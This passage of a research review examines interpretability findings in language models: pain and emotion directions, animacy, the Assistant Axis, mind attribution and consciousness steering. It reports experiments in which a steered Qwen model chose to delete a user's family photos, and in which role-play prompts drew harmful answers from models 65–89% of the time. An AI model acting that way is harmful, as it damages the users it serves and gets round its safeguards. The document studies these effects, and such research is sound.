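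The resulting pain direction had an average cosine of only 0.12 with fear and 0.21 with negative emotion. But when Tagliabue and colleagues compared every concept with neutral sentences instead, the cosines rose to 0.58 and 0.77. By that measure, pain was closer to negative emotion (0.77) than fear was (0.66).

The choice of comparison can cause such a change even when nothing in the model changes. Suppose pain, fear, negative emotion and bad events each consist of one unit of a common unpleasantness and one unit of something specific, while bodily sensations are one unit of something else, with all these components perpendicular to one another. When the pain and fear directions are each computed against neutral sentences, their cosine is 0.5. Three of the five controls contain the common unpleasantness, so subtracting the average control from the pain direction removes 60% of it and also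 subtracts a little of what is specific to fear. The cosine with fear then falls to 0.12.

The low cosines are therefore weak evidence that pain is separate. Better evidence comes from two sets of pain sentences, one written to a strict template and the other in freer language. When each set was compared with neutral sentences, the two resulting pain directions had a cosine of 0.92, higher than the 0.77 between pain and negative emotion. So pain can be distinguished from general unpleasantness even without subtracting the other unpleasant states.

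Conversations also affected projections onto the pain direction differently from those onto the fear and negative emotion directions. Tagliabue and colleagues projected 420 short conversations onto each direction and expressed the results in standard deviations from each model's average. The pain projection averaged 0.43 when the user insulted, threatened or otherwise mistreated the model, and −0.60 when the user described their own suffering. The fear and negative emotion projections were higher when the user described their own suffering. Average word vectors from older methods such as word2vec separated pain sentences from controls but did not reproduce the gap between mistreatment and user suffering, so word co-occurrence alone probably doesn't explain it.

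"Pain" may not be the best name for the direction, which may partly represent hostility or feelings of worthlessness. Conversations about a user's migraine, broken arm or kidney stone had the lowest pain projection of all 21 categories, below even casual chat. The conversations also differed in more than who was harmed, since the model faced hostility while the user faced grief or illness. When the researchers rewrote three kinds of hostile conversation so that users directed the same words at themselves, the projection's rise above neutral conversations shrank by only about half.

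Steering gives some further evidence of separation. Tagliabue and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B to stop denying that it has feelings, then asked it to choose between a button that deleted the user's family photos and a harmless one. The table shows how often it chose to delete the photos.

| Steering direction | When the other button did nothing | When the other button turned on a lamp |
|---|---|---|
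| None | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 13% | 8% |
| Fear | 3% | 7% |
| Sadness | 59% | 10% |
| Pain | 75% | 83% |

If the pain direction worked only through general unpleasantness, fear should have had a similar effect. Sadness was the pain direction's closest neighbor, with a cosine of 0.38. It had a similar effect to pain when the other button did nothing, but not when that button turned on a lamp. A researcher who used only the first comparison could have concluded that the two directions do the same thing.

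The choices don't show that the model wanted to cause harm or to escape pain. On about half of the prompts, the model steered toward pain named the harmful button both when asked which button was better and when asked which was worse. It was also less likely than the unsteered model to choose a button that promised to relieve its pain. The effects appeared only in a narrow range of steering strengths, and the button experiments covered only Qwen 2.5 models.

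## Animacy as a candidate for the shared axis

Animacy, the difference between living creatures and lifeless things, is an obvious candidate for an axis connecting human partners with mental capacities. Humans are animate and computers are not, and in most of the text that models learn from, only animate things have emotions or pay attention. A single animacy axis could therefore align Metzgar's partner direction with all ten of her mental dimensions. But "animate" covers several properties, and the explanation depends on which of them the model represents.

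### Five properties in one word

Serra, Pandeirada and VanArsdall (2024) point out in *Animacy in cognition* that animate things are alive and can think, reproduce and move purposefully, and that people see them as similar to humans. The table scores six things on five such properties, with 1 for clearly having the property, 0 for lacking it, and ½ for partial or disputed cases. The scores are common-sense judgments, not survey results.

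| | Alive | Moves by itself | Has a mind | Acts on purpose | Resembles a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Tree | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corpse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Chatbot | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | ½ |

A stone would score 0 on everything, so the usual animate–inanimate contrast, dog minus stone, is (1, 1, 1, 1, ½). Person minus chatbot is (1, 1, ½, ½, ½). If a model gave each property its own direction, with the directions perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between these two contrasts would be 0.95. A researcher could easily conclude that the model has a single animacy axis, when it has five separate directions for properties that happen to vary together in the examples.

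Less typical examples separate the properties. The vector for tree minus stone isolates being alive, and its cosine with the vector for person minus chatbot is 0.60. A corpse is human but inanimate, and a dog is animate but neither human nor AI.

### An animacy axis in the brain

Neuroscientists have had the same problem with the visual cortex. Pictures of animals and objects produce different activity in the ventral temporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that helps people recognize what they see. *Principles of coarse-scale functional organization in occipitotemporal cortex*, an analysis of brain scans, reports the same map of animate and inanimate preferences in three people who saw 720 kinds of object.

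Within this region, activity varies gradually from objects and insects to birds and mammals. Mammals could be at the animate end because people credit them with more of a mind, or because they look more like typical animals. Thorat, Proklova and Peelen (2019), in *The nature of the animacy organization in human ventral temporal cortex*, separated these explanations by choosing, from 40 animals, 12 for which the two properties were nearly uncorrelated. For example, people credit a dolphin with more thoughts and feelings than a trout, but the two can be about equally easy to recognize as animals.

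Thorat and colleagues used the brain activity of 17 people to train a classifier to distinguish pictures of animate and inanimate things, then used it to score the 12 animals, along with humans and three inanimate things. The apparent single axis behind these scores combined at least two properties. The scores correlated with ratings of thought and feeling after the researchers removed the effect of appearance (0.23), and with appearance after they removed the effect of the ratings (0.12). Together, the two properties predicted the scores almost as well as noise in the data allowed (0.37 out of a possible 0.39).

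Jozwik, Najarro and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling five dimensions of animacy in human brain and behaviour*, studied five properties: being alive, looking like an animal, having agency, being able to move, and being unpredictable. An algorithm selected 128 pictures, including some of robots, plants and human organs, so that no two properties had a correlation above 0.36. Random selections gave correlations of up to 0.64.

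When 19 people rated how animate things were, their ratings depended most on whether each thing was alive and had agency. In their brain activity, being alive was the only one of the five properties tested that did not explain a significant share of the variance. The brain may rely on properties that are easier to see and usually accompany life. A direction computed from animate and inanimate examples could similarly represent properties that usually accompany life rather than life itself.

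Participants disagreed most about agency, and a robot was one of the pictures that divided them. Any human-versus-AI contrast includes this disputed property.

### The animacy hierarchy in grammar

Language models learn from text, and many languages treat words differently depending on how animate their referents are. Linguists summarize these patterns in a hierarchy:

I > you > he, she, they > relatives > other humans > animals > objects

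In one dialect of Wambaya, an Australian language, nouns for humans have the plural ending "-man", nouns for other living creatures have "-ma", and nouns for objects have none. Animacy has weaker effects in English. Speakers prefer "John's book" to "the book of John", but less strongly when the owner is inanimate.

This hierarchy depends more on closeness to the speaker than on biology, so humans rank above dogs. When people rate animacy directly, they don't rank humans above animals. *Embedding derived animacy rankings offer insights into the sources of grammatical animacy* (Li, 2025) cites a survey of 126 students in which "dog", "cow", "baby" and "mother" averaged above 95 out of 100. "Teacher" and "queen" scored around 90, about the same as "spider" and "worm". In a larger survey of 1,200 nouns, animals scored higher than humans on being alive, able to reproduce and likely to move.

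The partner direction doesn't correspond neatly to either ranking. A human partner and an AI partner have the same grammatical rank because both are "you". They are far apart when ranked by whether they are alive, but a dog and a chatbot are also far apart on that ranking.

### Animals above humans in word vectors

Li tested two older models, BERT and GPT-2, to see which ranking their word vectors follow. She averaged each word's hidden states over up to 30 sentences. Her animacy direction was the difference between the mean for animal words such as "cat" and the mean for object words such as "rock". She then projected 170 words onto it, including 46 nouns for humans and 31 pronouns.

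In BERT, animals ranked above humans and humans above objects at every layer. GPT-2 had the same order in 11 of its 12 layers, but the difference between animals and humans was reliable in only four. Nouns for humans generally ranked above pronouns, the reverse of the grammatical hierarchy. First-, second- and third-person pronouns mostly did not differ reliably, although "I" was perhaps the most animate word in the middle layers of GPT-2.

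Li concludes that the projections match human perception and that grammatical animacy must have another source, such as innate biases. But the method favors animals, because the direction was computed from the same animal words that it ranks. Suppose animals differ from objects by c + d, where c is what all animate things share and d is specific to animals. Humans differ from objects by c + h, where h is specific to humans. If c, d and h are perpendicular and have length 1, the animacy direction is (c + d)/√2. Animals then project 1.41 from the objects and humans only 0.71, though both differences include all of c.

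A direction computed from human and object words would reverse the order of animals and humans, so the result is weak evidence about how a model ranks them. The match with human ratings is also weak, since Li compares only the order of the categories. Averaging the animal and human directions, or computing the direction from separate words, would be a fairer test. The partner direction has the same problem, because it will contain whatever is specific to humans as well as what they share with other animals.

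### Machines that live and peanuts in love

Context can change a word's usual animacy. In a 2006 experiment, people heard stories in which ordinary objects behaved like humans. In one, an oar cried after a boating accident. The N400, a brain response to unexpected words, was strong when the oar was first mentioned. By the third mention, the N400 was no stronger for the oar than for a sailor in the same story.

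*When Language Models Fall in Love* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2023) repeated this and related experiments, including one about a peanut in love, with ten models from the GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA families. It measured how improbable the critical words were under each model. The models also adapted, but only the largest ones treated the oar and the sailor alike by the third mention. To rule out simple repetition, another experiment ended a story about a talking diamond with either "foolish" or "valuable". The models assigned a higher probability to "foolish" after the story and to "valuable" without it.

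Adding a single verb can shift a model's predictions about an object toward those for a person. Hanna and colleagues compared a model's next-word probabilities after "The chair spoke and began to", after "The chair began to", and after the latter phrase with a person in place of the chair. Across 10,000 such sentences, adding a verb like "spoke" had this effect in every model. Verbs for mental activities had a slightly larger effect than verbs for physical ones.

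This doesn't prove that the models represent the chair as animate. "Spoke" could make "laugh" more probable whoever is speaking, and Hanna and colleagues accept that their behavioral tests can't show how the models adapt. A sentence like "The woman spoke about the chair, which began to" would help test this, because it keeps "spoke" but leaves the chair an ordinary object.

*Animate, or Inanimate, That is the Question for Large Language Models* (Ranaldi, Pucci and Zanzotto, 2024) included Llama-2-13B-Chat, the model Metzgar studied, in a version of the experiment that asked models to rate their own surprise from 0 to 30. The ratings for animate objects also fell as the stories went on. Since a few words can change how a model treats an object, the label in Metzgar's instructions could change a partner's animacy in the same way.

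Writers can portray a machine as animate without making it human-like. *Living Machines* (Coll Ardanuy, Wilson and colleagues, 2020) collected 593 sentences about machines from nineteenth-century books. Annotators marked a machine as animate if the sentence gave it traits of a living being, and also as human-like if the machine seemed capable of feeling and of human emotions. They marked 201 machines as animate, but only 81 of those as human-like.

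For example, one sentence compares servants to "mere machines" that move "without feeling". The annotators counted these machines as animate but not human-like. They counted a vehicle that "squeaked a pitiful warning" as both. Human-likeness was harder to judge. The annotators' agreement score was 0.50 for human-likeness and 0.74 for animacy, where 1 is perfect agreement.

To detect animacy automatically, Coll Ardanuy and colleagues hid the word for the machine and had BERT predict what could fill the gap. For "why should one say that the machine does not live?", the top predictions were "man" and "person". They then averaged the animacy of the predicted words to score the machine. The best version of the method reached 0.79 for detecting animacy but only 0.63 for detecting human-likeness, on a measure where 1 is perfect.

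These sentences could help show what the partner direction represents. Higher projections onto it for all the animate machines would suggest a broad animacy component. If only the human-like machines had higher projections, feeling or resemblance to humans would be a better explanation.

### The search for an animacy circuit

If a model has one general mechanism for animacy, the same components should handle animacy in different sentences. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for such a mechanism in GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. They did this by searching for a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections that is enough to reproduce a behavior.

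They used 9,532 pairs of unfinished sentences that differ only in the verb:

- "The victim was examined by the", which calls for a person
- "The victim was blinded by the", which calls for an inanimate cause

For each sentence, Punzo and colleagues averaged the model's scores for over 400 nouns for people as the next word, then subtracted the average for a similar number of inanimate nouns. The result should be positive for the first sentence in each pair and negative for the second. The models got both signs right in 45–50% of pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. The circuit search used only those pairs.

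To test a circuit, they ran the second sentence but replaced the activity on the circuit's connections with activity from the first. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the difference between the two sentences that this restores:

faithfulness = (patched − second) / (first − second)

For example, if the first sentence scores 2, the second −1 and the patched run 1.55, faithfulness is 0.85. Punzo and colleagues used 0.85 as their threshold. Qwen reached it with 1.74% of its connections, and the other models needed 7–13%. Disabling the 20 most important connections brought faithfulness below 0.1 in every model, while disabling random ones lowered it much less.

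The circuits were spread over many layers and consisted mostly of feed-forward blocks. The two kinds of verb were already distinct before the first layer. Later feed-forward blocks turned this difference into a preference for people or things. That fits a co-occurrence account, since text often mentions people examining things and rarely mentions storms doing so.

The circuits did not transfer reliably to other sentences. Punzo and colleagues tested them on sentences from BLiMP, a standard grammar test, and with names in place of ordinary nouns. The table shows the circuits' accuracy, with the full model's in parentheses.

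| Model | New sentences, same nouns | Same sentences, names | New sentences, names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 95% (85%) | 69% (100%) | 5% (86%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% (92%) | 83% (100%) | 47% (84%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91% (89%) | 89% (100%) | 17% (94%) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 33% (84%) | 79% (100%) | 52% (94%) |

When both the sentences and the possible endings changed, the full models still did well but the circuits failed, so other parts of the models must contribute. Punzo and colleagues conclude that they found a robust circuit for this task, but not a universal one for animacy.

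The models may still have a common animacy axis despite this failure. Circuits often depend on the examples used to find them, and the circuits found separately for nouns and for names overlapped substantially (0.4–0.7, where 1 means identical). The 5% for GPT-2 also looks more like a bias toward inanimate names than a loss of information, because the correct ending in the BLiMP sentences is always animate.

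All the animate nouns were words for people, such as "officer" and "farmer", which is a more important limitation for the question of human partners. The circuit may distinguish people who act on purpose from impersonal causes, and it might group a dog with either.

### Animacy ratings and brain activity

A comparison with human brain activity gives another reason not to assume that models organize animacy as people do. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) had 20 people and five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rate 766 words from eight Mandarin stories on ten dimensions, including animacy, emotion, attention and socialness. The researchers also recorded magnetic signals from the brains of a person telling the stories and 22 people listening to them.

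Hong and colleagues used the ratings to predict how the listeners' brain activity followed the speaker's. Overall, the models' ratings worked as well as the human ones. But when the researchers compared which brain regions each dimension helped to link, the results from model and human ratings differed most for animacy. Larger models' animacy ratings also did not reliably correlate better with people's.

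The size of the difference depends on the measure. When the researchers added each model's ratings to a prediction of brain data that already included the human ratings, the animacy ratings did not significantly improve the prediction for any model, while the emotion ratings did for all five. So the models' animacy ratings were organized differently from the human ones but contained little extra information about the brain.

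Animacy was also more separate from the other nine dimensions in the models' ratings than in people's. We would expect the opposite if the models relied on a broad animacy axis for emotion and attention. However, nearly half of the words were verbs, and it is unclear what it means for a verb like "tell" to be animate. A model might rate "tell" low because it is not a living thing, while a person might rate it high because only people tell stories. The study also used only the models' answers, so it can't show which directions their hidden states contain.

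### What the partner direction could owe to animacy

Metzgar's interpretation depends on which part of animacy the partner direction contains. If that part is mainly having a mind, animacy is not a rival explanation, because the direction would still concern minds. But if it is being alive or moving, the direction could align with emotions and attention only because living, moving things usually have both. Metzgar's biological prompts align less with the direction, but this is only weak evidence against being alive as the main component, because the prompts' technical wording could also explain it.

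Unusual partners would help tell these possibilities apart. A researcher could complete the instruction "You are talking to" with each item in the table below and project the hidden state onto the partner direction. Each entry shows whether the projection should be closer to that of a human or an AI partner if the direction represented only the property at the top of its column.

| Partner | Being alive | Moving by itself | Having a mind | Resembling a human | Being natural |
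|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | human | human | human | AI | human |
| A tree | human | AI | AI | AI | human |
| A corpse | AI | AI | AI | human | human |
| A stone | AI | AI | AI | AI | human |
| A wind-up toy mouse | AI | human | AI | AI | AI |
| A robot grieving for its owner | AI | human | human | either | AI |

Each property predicts a different pattern, so a crossed design like this could separate them even if the direction mixes several. However, the model may respond to the oddness of talking to a stone. Repeating the test with "You are looking at" would show whether the pattern depends on the idea of a conversation.

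A researcher could also test this question by steering along the partner direction while the model completes the circuit study's sentences about victims, with animals added to the possible endings. If steering toward "human" made "dog" and "horse" more probable as well as "officer" and "farmer", the direction would affect animacy in general. If only the words for people became more probable, it would be specific to humans.

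## Social roles, the assistant character and attributed minds

In a conversation with a language model, "human versus AI" can describe the character the model plays, the partner it addresses, or the entity the text is about. When a chat assistant explains robots to a student, the character is an AI, the partner is a human, and the text is about machines. When the same model plays a pirate for another chatbot, the character is human and the partner is an AI. A model may have a different direction for each distinction.

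Metzgar's experiments involve social roles, attributed minds and the assistant character. Her probe detects whether the model's conversation partner is a human or an AI, but her prompts about emotion and attention describe humans and AIs who aren't in the conversation. When she steered the model toward "human", the assistant's character changed, and it began to giggle and blush in its replies.

Training text gives some reason to expect the directions to differ. In novels and interviews, both speakers are usually human, which could align the directions for a human character and a human partner. In the conversations that developers use to train assistants, the character is an AI and the partner is usually a human, which could push the directions apart. A crossed design could measure this. The researcher would tell the model whether it and its partner are each a human or an AI, and which of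 the two to write about. This gives eight combinations, and the researcher would compute the direction for each distinction by averaging over the other two.

### Mapping the characters a model can play

A base model can continue text in the voice of almost any character. In post-training, developers turn it into a chat assistant and teach it to play one character by default. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B for a direction that measures how close the model is to this default character.

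Lu and colleagues used 275 roles, including editor, jester, ghost and hive. For each role, they gave the model five instructions to play it and asked 240 questions under each instruction, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. Another language model judged whether each of the role's 1,200 answers played the role fully, played it partly while still identifying as an AI, or didn't play it at all. They then averaged the middle-layer hidden states over all the tokens of the answers, separately for full and partial role-play, so one role could produce two vectors. This gave 377 to 463 role vectors per model.

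The first principal component of these vectors ran from characters such as bards, ghosts and leviathans to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The roles fell in very similar positions along it in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The models' ordinary answers, given without any role, projected almost to the evaluator end. On a scale where the roles span 0 to 1, the ordinary answers were 0.03 from the end, compared with at least 0.27 on each of the next nine components. The ordinary answers were not used to compute the components, so the method did not force this result.

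This component captures a different share of the variation in each model. Explaining 70% of the variance among the role vectors takes 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The first component is the largest, so it must account for at least 17.5% of the variance in Gemma (70/4), 8.8% in Qwen and 3.7% in Llama. In ordinary chat answers, all the role components together account for 19–34% of the variance in hidden states. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the answers.

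Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as a difference in means, the average for ordinary answers minus the average for fully played roles. In the middle layer, the cosine between this axis and the first principal component was above 0.71 in every model, so the two were less than 45 degrees apart. They recommend the difference in means because the first component doesn't always have the same meaning. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, it did not place the default assistant at one end.

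### Steering away from the assistant

To test the axis, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles near the assistant end, such as lawyer and debugger. Models usually still call themselves an AI when playing these roles. The researchers steered the models along the axis and asked them questions such as "Who are you?"

Steering away from the assistant made all three models more likely to drop their AI identity. Qwen mostly took on human identities. In the role of a debugger, for example, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Gemma more often took on nonhuman identities, and Llama took on both kinds equally often. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, theatrical prose.

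Lu and colleagues tested models with prompts that ask them to play a character who would comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the models gave harmful answers 65–89% of the time. Steering toward the assistant substantially reduced that rate, usually because the model turned to a harmless version of the request.

### Role, register, helpfulness or departure from the default

Human characters appear at both ends of the Assistant Axis, so it does not simply separate humans from machines. Consultants and reviewers are near the assistant end, while hermits and pilgrims are at the far end with nonhumans such as ghosts and whales. If the axis separated AI from human characters, steering away from the assistant should have made Gemma take on human characters as well, but it did not. In Llama, "robot" is at the opposite end of the third principal component from idealists and evangelists.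 Principal components are perpendicular, so at least part of the difference between robotic and passionate characters is separate from the first component.

Lu and colleagues report that the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, although the demon gave harmful answers more often. Helpfulness therefore doesn't explain these two distances, though it would explain those of the consultant and tutor roles.

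Register, the style of writing that suits a situation, is a better candidate. Reviewers write plainer, more orderly prose than bards, and a vector averaged over every token of an answer will contain that difference. In Qwen, the traits furthest from the assistant include "dramatic" and "enigmatic". However, Alex Carter's introduction is ordinary professional prose, so steering can change the character without making the style theatrical.

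The axis is the difference between ordinary and role-played answers, so it must also contain some general departure from the default. Part of that departure is whether the model calls itself an AI. Lu and colleagues counted a role as fully played only if the answer didn't mention being an AI, while ordinary answers could mention it. This choice of answers builds a human-versus-AI difference into the axis, even though the axis as a whole doesn't follow that distinction.

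A crossed design could separate these readings. The model could play a consultant who speaks in verse and a ghost who writes plain memos, each with and without a statement that the speaker is an AI. The projections would show how much role, register and self-description each contribute.

### The axis before post-training

Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis exists before post-training by running the base version of Gemma 2 27B on the same role-played answers. The first principal components of the base and assistant versions had a cosine similarity of 0.93, the second components 0.87, and the third 0.83. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, says the base and post-trained axes look very similar.

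However, the assistant version had written all the answers, and the base model only read them. The high cosines therefore show that the two models distinguish the characters' writing in much the same way, but not that the base model would arrange characters of its own similarly.

Steering gives more direct evidence. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the assistant versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the hidden states of the base versions while those models completed phrases such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". With steering toward the assistant, the speakers in the completions were more often therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and less often people with a religious or spiritual purpose. They also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful.

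Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters in the base model and acquires associations such as being an AI during post-training. If so, "AI character" would be a poor name for the axis in the base model and a partly correct one in the post-trained model. Post-training hardly changes the axis's direction, but it changes which other concepts are associated with it.

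### Attributing minds to robots, animals and oceans

Post-training can also change the angle between two directions. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (March 2026), Kim, Street and colleagues used a psychological questionnaire to examine how models attribute minds to the entities a text describes. Its questions included how much consciousness the average robot has and to what extent a cheetah experiences emotions.

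For each question, they wrote one response that affirmed the mental attribute and one that denied it. The mind-attribution direction is the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the last token. They also computed a safety direction by subtracting activations for compliant responses to harmful instructions from those for refusals. For a theory-of-mind direction, they subtracted activations for incorrect inferences about what story characters think and want from those for correct inferences.

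Kim and colleagues computed the mind-attribution, safety and theory-of-mind directions in both the base and assistant versions of Llama-3-8B. In the last layer, the mind-attribution and safety directions were nearly perpendicular in the base version (97 degrees, cosine −0.12) and clearly opposed in the assistant version (122 degrees, cosine −0.53). Averaged over all 32 layers, the cosine changed much less, by −0.167. The average cosine between the theory-of-mind and safety directions barely changed (+0.001).

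Both versions processed the same responses, so differences in wording alone can't explain why the angle changed. The pretraining text can't explain it either, because both versions share it. The change must come from post-training, although the post-training text has its own co-occurrences.

### The subject-matched control

Kim and colleagues tested whether the angle changed because post-training affects how a model represents robots and chatbots in general. They kept the subjects of the questions but replaced the mental attributes with physical or functional ones, such as a robot's durability instead of its consciousness, or a cheetah's speed instead of its emotions. The average cosine with the safety direction changed by only +0.036, which was not statistically significant, so the subjects alone don't explain the rotation. If the control responses used the same phrasing as the originals,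 the contrast between affirming and denying doesn't explain it either.

However, affirming the attribute is correct in the control questions, since cheetahs are fast and robots are durable, but wrong in many of the mental ones. Most people would say that televisions have no emotions and mountains have no free will. The rotation might therefore reflect unfounded claims in general, not just those about minds. False physical claims, such as that a mountain has wheels, would make a better control. The theory-of-mind result counts somewhat against this explanation, because the theory-of-mind direction also separates right from wrong answers and did not rotate on average.

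It is also unclear how unusual a change of −0.167 is. Another control, with different subjects and no mental attributes, changed by +0.117, so post-training can move an unrelated direction by a similar amount with the opposite sign. The p-values are too small because their calculation assumes that the 32 layers are independent, when each layer's hidden state is the previous layer's plus an addition.

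Kim and colleagues also weakened the models' trained tendency to refuse and studied how their answers changed. Across Llama-3-8B and two Gemma 2 models, this raised ratings of the minds of chatbots, machines, natural objects and animals by 1.6 to 2.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Performance on theory-of-mind tests did not change significantly.

The researchers conclude that models attribute less mind to nonhuman things as a side effect of training against misuse. Their evidence is that only 6 of the 260 harmful instructions used to find the safety direction presuppose any human-like qualities in the AI. But the researchers collected those instructions themselves, so the instructions may not reflect what the developers used in training. The developers may have trained the models directly to deny having feelings, in which case the lower ratings would be less of a side effect.

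### Steering toward claims of consciousness

*Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, July 2026) added a consciousness direction for the model's own character, defined as the difference in means between responses in which an AI affirms that it is conscious and responses in which it denies it. In Llama, the average angle between this direction and the safety direction widened from 94 to 100 degrees after post-training, while the angle between the mind-attribution and safety directions widened from 100 to 110 degrees.

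The consciousness and mind-attribution directions had a cosine of about 0.26, or an angle of roughly 75 degrees. Yet steering along the consciousness direction strongly affected the models' answers about other things. The table compares average ratings of mind for the three models with ratings from 500 Americans.

| Rated entities | People | Models, no intervention | Models, weakened refusals | Models, steered toward consciousness |
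|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 2.57 | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 |
| Technology | 1.86 | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 |
| Oceans, trees and other natural things | 2.36 | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 |
| Animals | 6.25 | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 |
| Humans | not asked | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 |

The ratings don't fit the title's claim that steering restores human beliefs. Steering moved the models' ratings closer to people's only for animals, and much further away for the other three categories. People rated the minds of animals 4.4 points higher than those of technology, while the steered models rated them only 0.7 points higher.

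All the steered ratings are close to 7, so the direction may partly push the model toward high ratings regardless of the question. The rating for humans hardly changed, which Kim and colleagues treat as an exception, but it was already at 7. In Gemma 2 9B, steering lowered the rating for humans from 7.72 to 6.84. Asking the steered models whether mountains have wheels would show whether the effect is specific to minds.

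Steering also brought the models' answers to 95 questions from a US social survey closer to people's. The questions covered religion, values, feelings, hope and freedom. This is better evidence for the claim in the paper's title, but a general push toward agreement might explain some of the change, since people lean toward believing in God, believing in life after death and feeling in control of their lives in the three examples that Kim and colleagues highlight.

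The models behind these averages differ widely. Without any intervention, Llama rated the minds of chatbots at 5.65, more than twice the human average, while the two Gemma models rated them below 1. Kim and colleagues compared directions before and after post-training only in Llama. Llama's mind-attribution direction opposes its safety direction, but it still rates the minds of chatbots highly, so the angle between the two directions doesn't predict the answers on its own. Kim and colleagues say they have not yet tested whether claims of consciousness cause the other changes.

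### Chat templates and self-description

How a model describes itself also depends on the format of the conversation. Chat software normally wraps each message in a chat template, a set of markers that show who is speaking. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) tested how removing this template affected eight assistant models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows how often the models denied having experience or abilities or described them as limited ("I'm just an AI"), and how often they claimed to have experiences ("I feel"), when answering prompts about themselves.

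| | Base version | Assistant version without template | Assistant version with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Claims of experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

Post-training makes disclaimers more common even without the template, and the template makes them more common still. Without the template, the assistant versions also claim to have experiences more often than the base versions do, but with it they almost never make such claims.

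In three of the models, Maczan computed a disclaimer direction as a difference in means. When the models ran without a template, adding this direction raised the disclaimer rate to roughly the rate with the template, or higher. The evidence from subtracting it is weaker. In Qwen 2.5 7B with the template, subtracting the direction lowered the rate by 10 percentage points, from 40% to 30%, but subtracting a random direction of the same length lowered it by 25 points.

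Disclaimers and claims of experience don't appear to be opposite ends of one axis. Opposite directions would have a cosine of −1, but the cosines between these directions were 0.17 to 0.44. The cosines may be positive because both kinds of answer are about the model itself. Steering away from disclaimers also mostly failed to produce claims of experience.

This complicates the meaning of the consciousness direction, which runs from denials to affirmations. Suppose the directions for claims and disclaimers have length 1 and a cosine of 0.3. Subtracting the disclaimer direction from the claims direction gives a vector 54 degrees from both the claims direction and the reverse of the disclaimer direction. Steering along it would both suppress disclaimers and encourage claims of experience, and the result wouldn't show which of the two changed the model's other answers.

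### How post-training can rotate two directions

Post-training could make the mind-attribution direction point partly opposite the safety direction without teaching the model that attributing minds is unsafe. Suppose the two directions are perpendicular in the base model, and post-training adds a vector t to both, representing the broad difference between what the assistant would and would not say. The assistant refuses harmful requests and denies that televisions have feelings, so t is added to the two directions with opposite signs. The cosine between them becomes −k² / (1 + k²), where k is the size of t relative to the original directions, just as it does when two contrast sets pick up the same nuisance difference with opposite signs.

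A cosine of −0.167, the size of the average change in Llama, requires a k of only about 0.45, while the −0.53 in the last layer requires about 1.06. The Assistant Axis would be a reasonable estimate of t. A researcher could compute it in Llama-3-8B and remove it from both directions. If the angle then returned to its value in the base model, that would mean the two directions are opposed because refusals and denials are both typical of the assistant.

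A comparison between base and assistant versions also has to use the same format for both. Maczan averaged the models' hidden states in each condition and drew a line from the base version's average to that of the assistant version with its template. Without the template, the assistant version was on average only 38% of the way along this line, so much of the apparent effect of post-training can depend on the template.

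Metzgar's result could be tested in the same way, because Meta released a base version of the Llama model she used. Researchers could give both versions the same conversations and the same prompts about emotion and attention, first as plain text and then with the chat template. If the partner and mental directions aligned equally well in both versions, pretraining would be enough to explain the alignment. If they aligned only in the chat version, post-training would be a likely cause, because it taught the model to deny that AI systems have feelings.

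## How to test for shared meaning

Comparing a model before and after post-training can show where an alignment comes from, but not whether the model treats the aligned concepts as the same. That depends on what later layers do with the two directions. "Shared meaning" can refer to any of three claims, listed here from weakest to strongest:

- Overlapping information: the projection onto one concept's direction helps predict the other concept.
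- Shared use: later layers respond to both directions in the same way, so one representation does the same job for both concepts.
- One concept: the model applies both concepts to the same things and draws the same conclusions from them.

Suppose the two concepts are animacy and whether a conversation partner is human or an AI. Their information overlaps if projections onto the animacy direction help predict whether the partner is human. Their use is shared if the layers that make "wants" more probable after "the dog" than after "the stone" respond in the same way to the difference between a human and an AI partner. If the model had only one concept for both, it would attribute human traits such as surnames and jobs to dogs. Capable models don't do this, so for concepts that people easily distinguish, shared use is usually the strongest claim worth testing.

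### Theories of representation

Philosophers disagree about what makes an internal state represent something. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein survey the main theories and argue that language models meet the conditions of each.

According to informational accounts, a state represents what it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. Fred Dretske's version requires the state to make the fact certain, while weaker versions require only that it make the fact more probable. Probes test for this kind of information. But if two properties usually occur together, a state that carries information about one also carries some about the other. The weaker versions are therefore easy to satisfy, and satisfying them shows only that the information overlaps.

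Jerry Fodor added that a representation must affect behavior. In the model trained on Othello games, a sufficiently powerful probe could work out the board from traces of past moves, even if the model never did. Researchers ruled this out by editing the hidden states, which changed the moves the model predicted. Showing that a model uses a direction in the same way for different concepts also requires evidence from interventions.

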